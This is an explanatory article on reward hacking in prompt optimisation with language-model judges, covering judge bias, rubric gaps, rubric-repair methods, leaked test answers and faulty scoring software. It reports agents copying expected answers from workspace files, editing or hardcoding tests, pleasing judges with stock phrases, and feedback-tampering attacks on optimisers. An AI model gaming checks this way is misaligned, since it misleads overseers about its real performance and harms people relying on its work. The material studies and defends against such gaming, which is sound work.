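| 5 | Score limits for subscription leaks in interface code | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric produced no measurable improvement. The last round kept the wording and only had the judge write its rationale before its score instead of after it, and agreement rose from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent.

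A language model writes one token at a time, which may explain why the order of the judge's score and rationale matters. A rationale written before the score can influence it, but one written afterwards can only justify it. The order also matters for prompt optimisation because the optimiser model works from the judge's comments, and comments written after the score may not describe what determined it.

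The improvement looks larger than it is because round 5 was the worst of the six. The new order gained three repositories over the original rubric. That exceeds the usual variation of one case between runs, so the gain may well be real, but each round was run only once. Rounds 2 to 5 differ from the original by at most two repositories, too little to show that their changes did harm.

Senior engineers supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 repositories. A strong model supplied the other 39, after being tuned until its scores came within 0.3 of the engineers' on average. Most of the table therefore measures agreement with another model, as Wahi admits.

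The same problem affects a second finding. A judge prompt tuned on the 15 repositories with human scores reached 80 per cent agreement on those, but 51.9 per cent on all 54. Wahi treats this as overfitting to a small sample. If the prompt matched the same 12 of the 15 both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent. Overfitting could well cause such a fall, but a model scored those 39 repositories, so part of the fall may come from comparing the judge with model scores instead of human ones.

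Other experiments confirm that a judge's scores depend on details of its prompt unrelated to quality. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shifted with the order of the score descriptions, the labels for the scores and the choice of reference answer. It recommends listing the descriptions from highest to lowest, using letters or Roman numerals as labels, and including a reference answer that deserves full marks. Like those in Wahi's last round, these changes concern structure more than content.

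A more detailed rubric can make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, a GPT judge's average score for a model trained on biased answers fell from 7.04 to 6.60 when the judge used a more detailed rubric. To reduce gaming, the rubric has to stop the judge from preferring an empty answer to a good one.

### Panels of judges

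A panel of different models should be harder to please than one judge. Suppose each judge k gives the score

R̂_k = R + b + b_k + ε_k

where b is a bias that all the judges share and b_k is one judge's own. Averaging over many judges shrinks the individual biases, provided they point in different directions, and the noise. The shared bias b remains in full. Taking the lowest score instead of the average means that a phrase has to win over every judge, but it also lets the most rigid judge decide, including one that rejects correct reasons for lacking a standard phrase.

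Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, provide direct evidence from prompt optimisation. They used a version of ProTeGi, which revises prompts from written criticism, on questions from Swiss law examinations. Each search ran for six rounds, with 60 questions for criticism and 240 for choosing the best prompt, before a final test on 2,541 others. For each of four agent models, they ran separate searches against a lenient judge, Qwen3 32B, and a strict one, DeepSeek-V3, then had the other judge score the results. For the agent model that was also Qwen3 32B, they added a search against a panel of three judges, counting only the lowest score. The table shows how many points that agent gained over its original prompt.

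| Judge during the search | Gain according to Qwen3 32B | Gain according to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | +4.20 | +3.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.00 | +2.79 |
| Panel of three | +0.99 | −0.78 |

The search against the panel gained 0.79 points by the panel's own scoring, which is within the margin of error. The panel may have blocked gains that depended on pleasing a single judge. Using the lowest of three scores may also have given the search too little information, since one low score can hide an improvement that the other two judges recognise. No human graded the answers, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

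Elganayni and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a strict judge is safer. For three of the four agent models, prompts optimised for the lenient judge raised the strict judge's scores more than prompts optimised for the strict judge did. The strict judge's feedback led to prompts full of narrow rules about particular statutes and invented legal terminology, including a "conceptual framework" that lawyers don't use to solve cases. Elganayni and colleagues therefore recommend optimising with a lenient judge. This makes sense if the aim is a prompt that scores well with several judges, but such a prompt may appeal to a taste the judges share without improving the legal quality of the answers.

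Judges from different model families seem to share some preferences. Wahi notes that earlier studies found them erring in the same directions. Wang and colleagues found a possible example when they tested their gamed models on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The model that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the cleanly trained one, although it had become much worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the new judge also favoured the habits the model had learned. Adding this judge to a panel as an independent check would not have revealed the problem.

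Wahi proposes a different kind of panel, in which one model plays four roles. An examiner lists the facts without scoring them, an advocate argues for a high score, a challenger argues for a low one, and an adjudicator decides. If the adjudicator confirms a serious fault, such as a memory leak, the score cannot exceed a fixed limit, however persuasive the advocate was. The limits address leniency more directly than another opinion would, but Wahi has not tested the design, and all four roles would inherit the model's biases.

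The remaining option is to compare the judge with people. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to check a judge's scores against human labels on a representative sample, and never to let it decide alone when the stakes are high. In a prompt loop, a sample soon stops being representative, because each revision changes the outputs that the judge assesses. Zhu and colleagues measure a judge's reliability on the current model's answers, and the same principle applies to the current prompt's outputs. The contract judge might agree well with the lawyers on reviews from the first prompt, none of which contain the preamble, and then accept almost any later review that begins with it. With ten contracts, the lawyers could find out whether this has happened by reading the eight reasons that the judge accepted.

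## Gaming what the rubric leaves out

A prompt can also earn an undeserved score even when the judge makes no mistakes. If the rubric omits something that matters, words it vaguely or gives it too little weight, the agent can meet every criterion and still do worse work.

The rubric in the contract example has such a gap, because it gives credit for finding the violating clause but deducts nothing for false alarms. Suppose the optimiser model adds the sentence "Report every clause that could conflict with any company rule, and name the rule." The agent then lists about forty clauses per contract. Nine of the ten lists contain the real violation and the right rule, and six also give an acceptable reason, so the measured reward rises from 0.52 to 0.84. The lawyers have to check about forty clauses to find the real violation, which may take as long as reading the contract themselves.

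### The perfect-judge test

A developer can tell this kind of gaming from judge error by asking whether a judge that applied each criterion exactly as written would still give the high score. The table assumes that the judge marked the first prompt's reviews correctly.

| Prompt | Measured reward | Perfect judge's score | Source of the undeserved gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.52 | 0.52 | – |
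| Wording revision (fixed preamble) | 0.64 | 0.52 | Judge error |
| Long-list revision | 0.84 | 0.84 | No penalty for false alarms |

If J_rub(p) is the average score that a perfect judge would give with the same rubric, the gap between measured reward and task reward splits into two parts:

g(p) = [Ĵ(p) − J_rub(p)] + [J_rub(p) − J(p)]

The first bracket is judge error, and the second is the fault of the rubric. Replacing the judge can shrink only the first.

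The test is inconclusive when a criterion is vague. "Gives an acceptable reason" doesn't specify what makes a reason acceptable, so two careful judges could disagree without either misapplying it. The people who wrote the rubric can then look at the disputed output. If they would reject it under the existing wording, the judge made a mistake, but if they would want to change the wording first, the problem is in the rubric.

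### Better judging, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues studied both parts of the gap by training weights with GRPO, so their results are only indirect evidence about prompts. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stood in for the perfect judge. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. The strong judge's matched on 92 per cent in both fields.

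To track judge error, they tested each model every 25 training steps and identified the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members would refuse. With the weak judge, it rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Some new credit will be wrong by chance even without gaming, so the rise is better evidence of gaming than the level.

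The two judges made the same types of mistake in almost the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 per cent of the mistakes, the judge gave credit for a requirement with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, it credited something the answer only implied, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Narrower criteria might prevent some errors that look like the judge's fault.

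The strong judge removed most of the judge error, but the medical answers still got worse in other respects. The panel of three models compared answers to 500 medical questions from the untrained model and the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 questions, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

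The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, and repeated this on HealthBench.

| Quality | Study's questions, before training | After | HealthBench, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
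| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

A stronger judge did reduce the loss of overall quality, by more than half in medicine and from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. But even in science, where it did best, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons made without a rubric.

### Easy to list, hard to forbid

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that check for the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that check for the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6 per cent. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

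During training with the strong judge, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When answers to a question met more presence criteria, they also tended to contain more claims and more false claims. The proportion of false claims barely changed, so the extra errors seem to have come from writing more.

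On HealthBench, where physicians gave 22.5 per cent of the weight to absence criteria, answers lengthened less and the overall rating fell less. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model had trained on the other rubrics and the questions differed. A more direct test would be to train the model on the same questions with more weight on faults, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave this for later work.

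The size of the decline also depends on how one defines quality. The judges without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it somewhat favours short answers. By the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, the model trained with the strong judge improved from 0.214 to 0.316. No doctors compared the answers side by side, and each configuration had only one training run. The experiment clearly shows that an answer can satisfy a rubric better without being judged better overall, but it doesn't establish which answers would serve patients better.

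Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect, without a panel, when training stops being useful. They give the model the rubric, collect its answers and measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. This "self-internalization gap" shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unaided. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. However, the gap measures how closely the model has come to follow the rubric, so it can't be used to detect omissions from the rubric.

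### What is known about prompts

Language models can exploit an incomplete goal without any change to their weights. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan et al., 2024) describes an agent whose goal is to increase engagement on Twitter. It reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. This can happen even when the engagement figures are accurate, because the goal leaves out toxicity. A prompt optimiser that receives engagement figures after every round would be rewarded for the same change, and could write the controversial style into a permanent instruction.

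The PrefPO experiments provide more direct evidence. Singhal and colleagues optimised prompts for 148 requests that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. Each prompt is the whole request, such as one for a summary of more than 300 words, and software checks only the explicit constraints. A revised prompt could therefore pass every check while asking for something the user didn't want. TextGrad scored 84.5 per cent and PrefPO 82.4 per cent, which didn't reveal the large difference in gaming that a separate judge reported. Singhal and colleagues count any prompt that games the criteria instead of genuinely satisfying them. This definition covers both judge error and missing criteria, so the gaming rates don't show how common each was.

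In the rubric-training study, Mahmoud and colleagues also put each medical question's rubric into the untrained model's prompt, and its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38 when the model couldn't see the rubric. A prompt can therefore produce strong rubric-following without training, even under careful judging. But the prompt contained a different rubric for each question, whereas an optimised prompt has to work for all of them. The panel also scored these answers only against the rubric, so it is unknown whether they were as long and error-prone as the trained model's.

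Biddulph and Carroll's sycophancy environment shows that a prompt optimiser can find and exploit a badly chosen reward, but they designed the reward to be exploitable. All this provides little direct evidence of how often omissions in ordinary rubrics mislead prompt optimisers. A better experiment would optimise a prompt against a typical rubric with a very accurate judge, then have experts compare the work produced before and after optimisation.

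### Attacking a rubric before using it

Developers can look for gaps in a rubric by asking a model to write a bad answer that scores well. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, made of 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind requested. Each task includes a packet of evidence and a certificate that lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. The model that writes the rubric does not see the certificate. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the packet contains no such number.

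The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as high as possible, honest or not.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the attack and an honest reference answer.
4. Another copy of Claude Opus 5, called the oracle, checks the attack against the certificate.

A rubric fails if the attack violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. In the ivermectin case, a Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%" on the grounds that there had been no prevention trials. Following this rubric, the judge gave 100 to the attacker's answer of "0.0%" and 36 to the honest answer, which explained that the evidence supports no estimate.

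On 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8 per cent for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26 per cent for those by GPT-5.4 Mini. On 45 tasks selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it ranged from 36 to 98 per cent. Rubrics that followed the certificates never failed on these 45 tasks, so the failures were avoidable. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rates for three models, but they remained between 22 and 49 per cent.

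These attacks resemble prompt optimisation more closely than weight training does, because a model with fixed weights reads the criteria and looks for gaps. However, the attacker writes a single answer rather than a prompt for many tasks, and it was told to ignore honesty. The failure rates are also uncertain because they change with the oracle. Using the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, Qin and colleagues found a rate of 33 per cent with Claude Opus 5 as the oracle, 76 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67 per cent with a Gemini model. Results also vary between drafts of a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six drafts for each hard task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks some failed while others withstood attack. A developer could therefore generate several drafts, attack them all and keep the one that performs best.

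*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by repairing the rubric after each successful attack. In its system, RubricArmor, an attacker writes an answer that earns full marks but contains a deliberate defect, and a separate quality judge must confirm that the defect is real and serious. In a simple example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three in a row without an accepted change.

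Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing answers, accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent, perhaps because some repairs addressed faults that didn't exist. The rubrics hardly grew, from an average of 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

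Models whose weights were trained with these rubrics did best on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. They also led on every measure that corrects for length or style, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues call indirect evidence of less gaming. Neither these results nor the accuracy on pairs shows how well the rubrics would withstand a new and determined attacker.

### Changing the rubric during training

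An attack before training can find only the faults the attacker thinks of. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric as the model learns. GPT-4.1 first writes a good reference answer, called an anchor, for each question. At each training step, a judge compares the highest-scoring attempt with the anchor. If the attempt exploits a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any later answer that breaks the prohibition scores zero. If the judge sees no gaming, it turns the most important difference in quality into a sharper criterion.

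One rubric required only that the answer be "a script". The user had wanted a sports commentary, but the model returned Python code, so CARE added a criterion that ruled out programming scripts. Another required detailed examples of how music affects plants, which CARE changed to at least two named studies or experiments.

With a fixed rubric, the trained model's win rate against the anchor answers peaked around step 100 of 300 and then fell. With CARE, it was still rising late in training and reached 47 per cent. The model trained with CARE also scored 10.7 on Arena-Hard-2.0, a separate benchmark, compared with 2.0 for the fixed rubric, so the gain extended beyond comparisons with the anchors that had shaped the rubrics. CARE depended on the anchors. Other leading models agreed with 95.2 per cent of the judge's decisions about gaming when it had an anchor, but only 65.3 per cent when it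 had none. Repairing the rubrics without anchors produced a model that did worse than the fixed-rubric model on two of three benchmarks.

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to write a rubric and predict a score for each action of an agent that works in many steps. It keeps updating this model on the agent's latest attempts. The method had the highest exact-match accuracy on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. The results show that rubrics that keep changing can guide an agent well, but because the questions have known answers, they are weaker evidence about open-ended work where an omission could go unnoticed.

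A simpler method leaves the criteria unchanged but uses only some of them at a time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same question were scored on the same subset, so their scores remained comparable. The idea is that a stock phrase that satisfies "well-organized" earns no reward when that criterion is missing. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5 per cent of the time. A variant called Block Dropout therefore removes similar criteria as a group.

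In science, a stronger judge's score for the ordinary 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Removing half the criteria at each step, known as dropout, reduced the fall to 16.4 points. It raised the average late score from 50.4 to 57.4 in science, but only from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. It also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote, and the contract rubric, with only three criteria, would have nothing to drop.

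Dropout may also help prompt optimisation less than it helps weight training. If all criteria have equal weight and a fixed number remain each time, a prompt's average score over many random subsets equals its score on the full rubric, so a search that averaged enough trials would rank prompts the same way as it would without dropout. Dropout could still affect which revisions pass a small first test, as long as the old and new prompts are scored on the same subset.

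### A revised rubric can be gamed too

The obvious objection to all these repairs is that the new rubric can be gamed too. Suppose the company gives the contract rubric a fourth criterion, worth 5 points, for reviews that flag no compliant clause. If the first prompt produces false alarms on one contract in ten, its score becomes 0.65 and the long-list revision's drops to 0.56, so the better prompt now ranks higher. But a review that reports nothing, which used to score 0, would now score 0.33.

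CARE shows a similar risk. An agent can meet the demand for two named studies by inventing them, unless the judge checks that they exist. When Li and colleagues kept sharpening criteria but switched off the repair of exploited ones, the win rate peaked around step 200 and then declined. They think faults in the rubrics may have accumulated, although it is unclear from the curve whether those faults were in the original criteria or the new ones.

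Revising the rubric also makes scores depend more on the model that decides what counts as a fault. If RubricArmor's quality judge wrongly condemns a good answer, the repair can turn that mistake into a criterion, which will then be part of every later score. The disagreement among oracles in ImpossibleRubrics suggests that such mistakes could be common on hard tasks.

Repairing a rubric can still be worthwhile despite this objection, since the new rubric only has to be harder to exploit than the old one. RubricArmor's accuracy levelled off after a few rounds as fewer attacks succeeded, and CARE kept improving the model for 300 steps. But an attacker may stop finding new exploits while the rubric still has gaps, and 300 steps is a short run.

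In a prompt loop, changing the rubric also makes old and new scores incomparable. The company would have to rescore the stored reviews from every prompt in its pool, though it wouldn't have to rerun the agent. It should also judge a new criterion by its effect on reviews the lawyers have already assessed, not by whether the agent's score goes up. The criterion should lower the scores of the forty-clause lists and the silent reviews without lowering those of the reviews the lawyers found useful.

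## Gaming the test cases and the scoring software

A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the rubric or the judge's preferences, and rewriting the rubric would not fix these. The agent may have found the expected answers, or the prompt may contain them. The scoring software may have filled in a high score for an output it couldn't read, or a reference answer may be wrong.

The perfect-judge test can't expose a copied answer either, because the answer is correct and deserves its marks. The error lies in expecting the agent to do as well on the next contract. If S(p) is the score that prompt p earns on a particular test set, then

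S(p) − J(p) = [S(p) − Ĵ(p)] + [Ĵ(p) − J(p)]

where Ĵ(p) is the measured reward on new tasks, with no stored answers within reach. The first bracket contains the effect of found and memorised answers, plus luck in the choice of cases. The second is the gap between measured reward and task reward, which default scores and wrong labels can widen.

Most of the evidence comes from Wahi, who describes incidents from real prompt optimisation rather than controlled experiments.

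### Answers within the agent's reach

In Wahi's early runs, agents could read files in a workspace that still held the results of previous evaluations, including the expected answers. They found and copied the answers. On a suite of 47 commercial contracts, an agent passed every case. Without the old results or the file tools, the same agent passed 68.1 per cent. Five other suites showed the same pattern.

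| Suite | Cases | Passed with answers in reach | Passed in clean environment | Clean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 47 | 32 | 68.1% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 17 | 6 | 35.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 17 | 12 | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 18 | 15 | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 19 | 15 | 78.9% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 9 | 8 | 88.9% |

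On the smallest suite the difference is one case, which might also appear in an ordinary rerun. The clean environment also lacked the file tools, so part of the difference may come from honest work that the agent could no longer do. Neither rerun variation nor the missing tools explains a jump from 6 cases to 17, or a perfect result on all six suites.

A prompt optimiser has no basis for choosing between prompts when they all score 100 per cent. It is more dangerous when only some prompts lead the agent to look for answers in the workspace, because the optimiser will then select those prompts. Wahi's automatic checks rejected three proposed revisions that told the agent to read files or run commands.

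An agent's prompt affects how readily it takes shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. In one task the correct count was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, so any pass meant an agent had taken a shortcut. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the value it required.

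Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts by hand and did not optimise any. On short programming problems, GPT-5 passed 92 per cent of the impossible tasks under a loose prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Wording mattered less on realistic tasks involving many files, where GPT-5 passed 66 per cent under a loose prompt and 54 per cent under a strict one.

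On the original, solvable programming problems, the four prompts made no statistically significant difference to the scores. An optimiser using only those scores would therefore have no basis for choosing the strict prompt, and a few faulty test cases would favour the loose one.

### A default score that beat the judge

The scoring harness can rate a broken prompt above a working one. In an early prototype of the loop that tuned Wahi's code-quality judge, one revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the harness silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for every quality. The mean error against human ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop chose the prompt with no rubric.

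An invented example shows how a constant score can have a lower average error than a judge's ratings. Suppose experts give five repositories 2, 3, 3, 4 and 2, and a generous judge gives them 4, 4, 5, 5 and 2. The judge's errors are 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, an average of 1.2. Recording 3 every time gives errors of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.6, although a constant can't distinguish good code from bad. A second measure, such as whether the ratings put the repositories in the right order, would have exposed the default score.

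Wahi reports that only a human audit caught the mistake, but also counts the incident among 13 rejections and reversions by automatic checks. The total therefore does not reliably measure what the checks would catch without people.

Scoring software can also fail to credit correct answers. In another case, a revised prompt asked the agent for a list of findings, but the harness expected a different data structure. The agent complied and its classifications were correct, but the scoring script crashed. Depending on how a harness handles the crash, such a prompt either halts the run or scores zero and is discarded.

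A rigid threshold can mislead the search without any crash. In the compliance suites, the agent's quotation A passes if it overlaps enough with the passage B that the human reviewer marked:

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.5

The score is the number of different tokens that the agent's quotation shares with the reviewer's marked text, divided by the number that appear in either. Wahi found that correct quotations failed this test when the agent left out boilerplate or shortened a long provision with an ellipsis. Suppose the reviewer marked 40 different tokens. An agent that quotes only the 18 that matter scores 0.45 and fails, while one that quotes all 40 and 30 others from the surrounding text scores 0.57 and passes. An optimiser could therefore raise the pass rate by telling the agent to quote more than the lawyers need.

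### When the prompt contains the test

An optimiser model learns by reading some of the cases, and it can copy what it reads into the prompt. GEPA's first check does not discourage this, because it reruns the revised prompt on the same three cases that led to the revision. The selection set discourages copying only if its cases are different. If the contract company used the same ten contracts to revise the prompt and to select the best version, a line naming the violating clause, the rule and the reason for one missed contract could raise the score by 0.10 but would not help with an eleventh contract.

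Published prompts contain less obvious examples. Agrawal and colleagues printed the prompt that GEPA produced for HotpotQA, the document-search benchmark. It contains instructions for GPT-4.1 Mini on how to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should target the region, for example "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

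The rule is useful for many questions. The example looks like a leftover from one training question, and the optimiser model could have seen what that question needed from the feedback on missing documents. However, the query doesn't contain the population figure, and it shows the agent what a shift to the wider region looks like, which the abstract rule might not.

The prompt for the agent's final answer even includes three complete questions with their answers, one of which asks who helped the artist Henry Flint create the comic *Zombo* (Al Ewing). They illustrate a rule that answers should be short and direct, but invented questions would illustrate it just as well. Because these questions are real, the agent will already have the answer if one of them comes up again.

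These stored cases can't explain much of GEPA's success on HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38 to 69 per cent on 300 separate test questions, a gain of 93 correct answers. But stored details can do other harm. One of the later prompts from the privacy benchmark includes an instruction to replace personal names with general descriptions, and its example contains what appears to be a real name from a user's query, so every later call to the agent would include that name.

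Wahi proposes a test for telling a lesson from a stored answer. A rule is a lesson if it would still be correct after someone replaced every case in the suite, and if it is correct because of the field rather than the test set. A payment limit taken from company policy passes, but the same limit fails if the optimiser guessed it because three failed cases happened to exceed it. The two rules may have identical wording, so a reader has to know where the number came from to tell them apart.

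By this test, the advice to search for a wider region is a lesson, and the Madeira query is a stored case attached to it. Deleting the query might make the advice harder to follow, so it is better to change its details. Wahi requires every example in a prompt to be anonymous, to reproduce the pattern of a case without quoting it, and to state the principle that separates the right action from the wrong one. A reviewing model looks for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case, and for names or identifiers that occur in only one case. The Madeira query has only five words, so the first check would miss it, but the second would catch it if no other case mentioned Madeira.

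A developer could also test whether the details in a prompt's example store answers by replacing the real place, date and names with invented ones, then running both versions on the old cases and on new ones. If the score falls only on the old cases, the details were storing answers. If it falls on the new cases as well, the original example contained useful guidance that the invented one lacks.

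### Gaming, or obedience to a bad target?

A wrong reference answer can make an optimiser remove knowledge from the prompt. The software that imported the human reviewers' decisions into Wahi's compliance suites labelled a clause compliant whenever its record lacked a particular marker, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It gave this wrong label to one agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses.

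The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge marked its report as a false alarm. The optimiser model then treated the report as an error to fix and deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Agreement with the labels improved while the agent got worse at its job. Wahi gives no figures for either change. The import fault resembles the default score of 3 because in both cases the software replaced missing information with an ordinary value that nobody questioned.

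This counts as gaming because the measured reward rose through an error in the reward itself. It differs from copying old results, because an agent that copied could have earned the same points by reading the contracts properly. But the agent could earn the point for the mislabelled agreement only by overlooking the missing clauses, so even an optimiser that did exactly what its developers asked would have deleted the rules.

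"Obedience to a bad target" therefore describes the cause better, and it calls for a different repair. Correcting the label would have preserved the tax rules, whereas tighter restrictions on what the optimiser or the agent could read would not. A developer could also instruct the optimiser model to report any label that conflicts with a written policy instead of adapting the prompt to that label, but this would have helped only if the model could read the policy or the reviewer's comment.

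The harm from a wrong label depends on what the other cases test. If two correctly labelled contracts in the suite also lacked tax clauses, deleting the rules would lose two cases to gain one, and the loop would reject the change. A single wrong label is most dangerous when its case is the only one testing a rule, which is more likely in suites of nine to 19 cases than in large ones. A deleted rule is also harder to notice than an added one, because someone who reads only the final prompt can't see what was removed.

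An outsider can deliberately give the optimiser a bad target. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on prompt optimisation in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, using GPT-4.1 as both agent and optimiser. Tampering with the feedback did much more damage than adding harmful requests to the training cases, and raised the share of harmful test requests that the agent fulfilled by up to 48 percentage points. That rise is measured from the start of a search to its worst step, so a developer who stopped at another step might see a smaller one.

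For one attack, the rise fell from 0.23 to 0.07 when Zhao and colleagues clearly marked which text came from users, so that the optimiser model was less likely to treat that text as genuine feedback. They found no loss of usefulness but acknowledge that the defence doesn't fully prevent the attack.

The optimiser responds to tampered feedback as it does to an inverted label, by changing the prompt to meet the target it is given. An import fault corrupts whichever records happen to lack a marker, while an attacker can choose the error that does the most harm. Developers may find an import fault by checking a random sample of labels, but guarding against an attacker also requires them to control who can write to the feedback.

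### Isolation and strict parsing

The surest way to stop an agent from copying answers is to keep them out of its environment. Wahi now clears old results from the workspace and removes the agent's file tools. The models that diagnose failures and draft revisions also have no file access and receive only the text that a coordinating program passes to them.

Telling an agent not to look at the answers is a weak substitute for removing its access to them. After Wahi removed the file tools, four cases timed out because the prompt still told the agent to read a reference file. A politely worded exception at the end of the relevant section fixed only two. All four passed when the exception moved to the top and stated that it took priority. If such a small change decides whether an agent obeys, developers shouldn't rely on instructions to protect the answers.

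Isolating an agent lowers its performance when the developer removes something it needs. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on the original tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code tailored to the tests.

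The contract agent needs file access to open the schedules attached to each agreement. The company could give it a workspace that contains only the current contract and the company rules, and keep the labels and earlier results on a separate system. It should also be wary of simple text filters like the one that rejected Wahi's three revisions, which looks for phrases that tell the agent to read or open files. That filter might well reject the legitimate instruction to read every schedule and annex, and miss a harmful instruction that uses other phrases.

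Strict parsing fixes faulty defaults. When the harness can't read an output, it should record a failure and never invent a valid score. For a pass-or-fail criterion, the failure can count as zero. When the metric is average error against human ratings, no substitute score is neutral, since any number between 1 and 5 may happen to be close to the ratings. It is safer to count unreadable outputs separately and not promote a prompt that produces them.

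This rule alone would also penalise the agent that returned correct findings in the wrong structure. Before running each revision, Wahi therefore checks that the software can still read the prompt and that the prompt still specifies the agreed output format. If the format has changed, the optimiser model is told why the revision failed the check and can correct it before the full evaluation.

### Canary cases

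Wahi discovered the copied answers through a badly written test case. Its reference answer required the agent to report the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, but the agents with access to old results gave it. Wahi now plants such a case, which he calls a canary, in each suite. With one canary among 47 cases, an honest agent can pass at most 46, or 97.9 per cent, so a perfect score triggers an audit.

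A canary can reveal a leak even when nobody knows how the agent got access to the answers, so it is useful against routes that nobody has thought of. Zhong and colleagues ran experiments on whole benchmarks in which every task is a canary, so the pass rate directly measures cheating.

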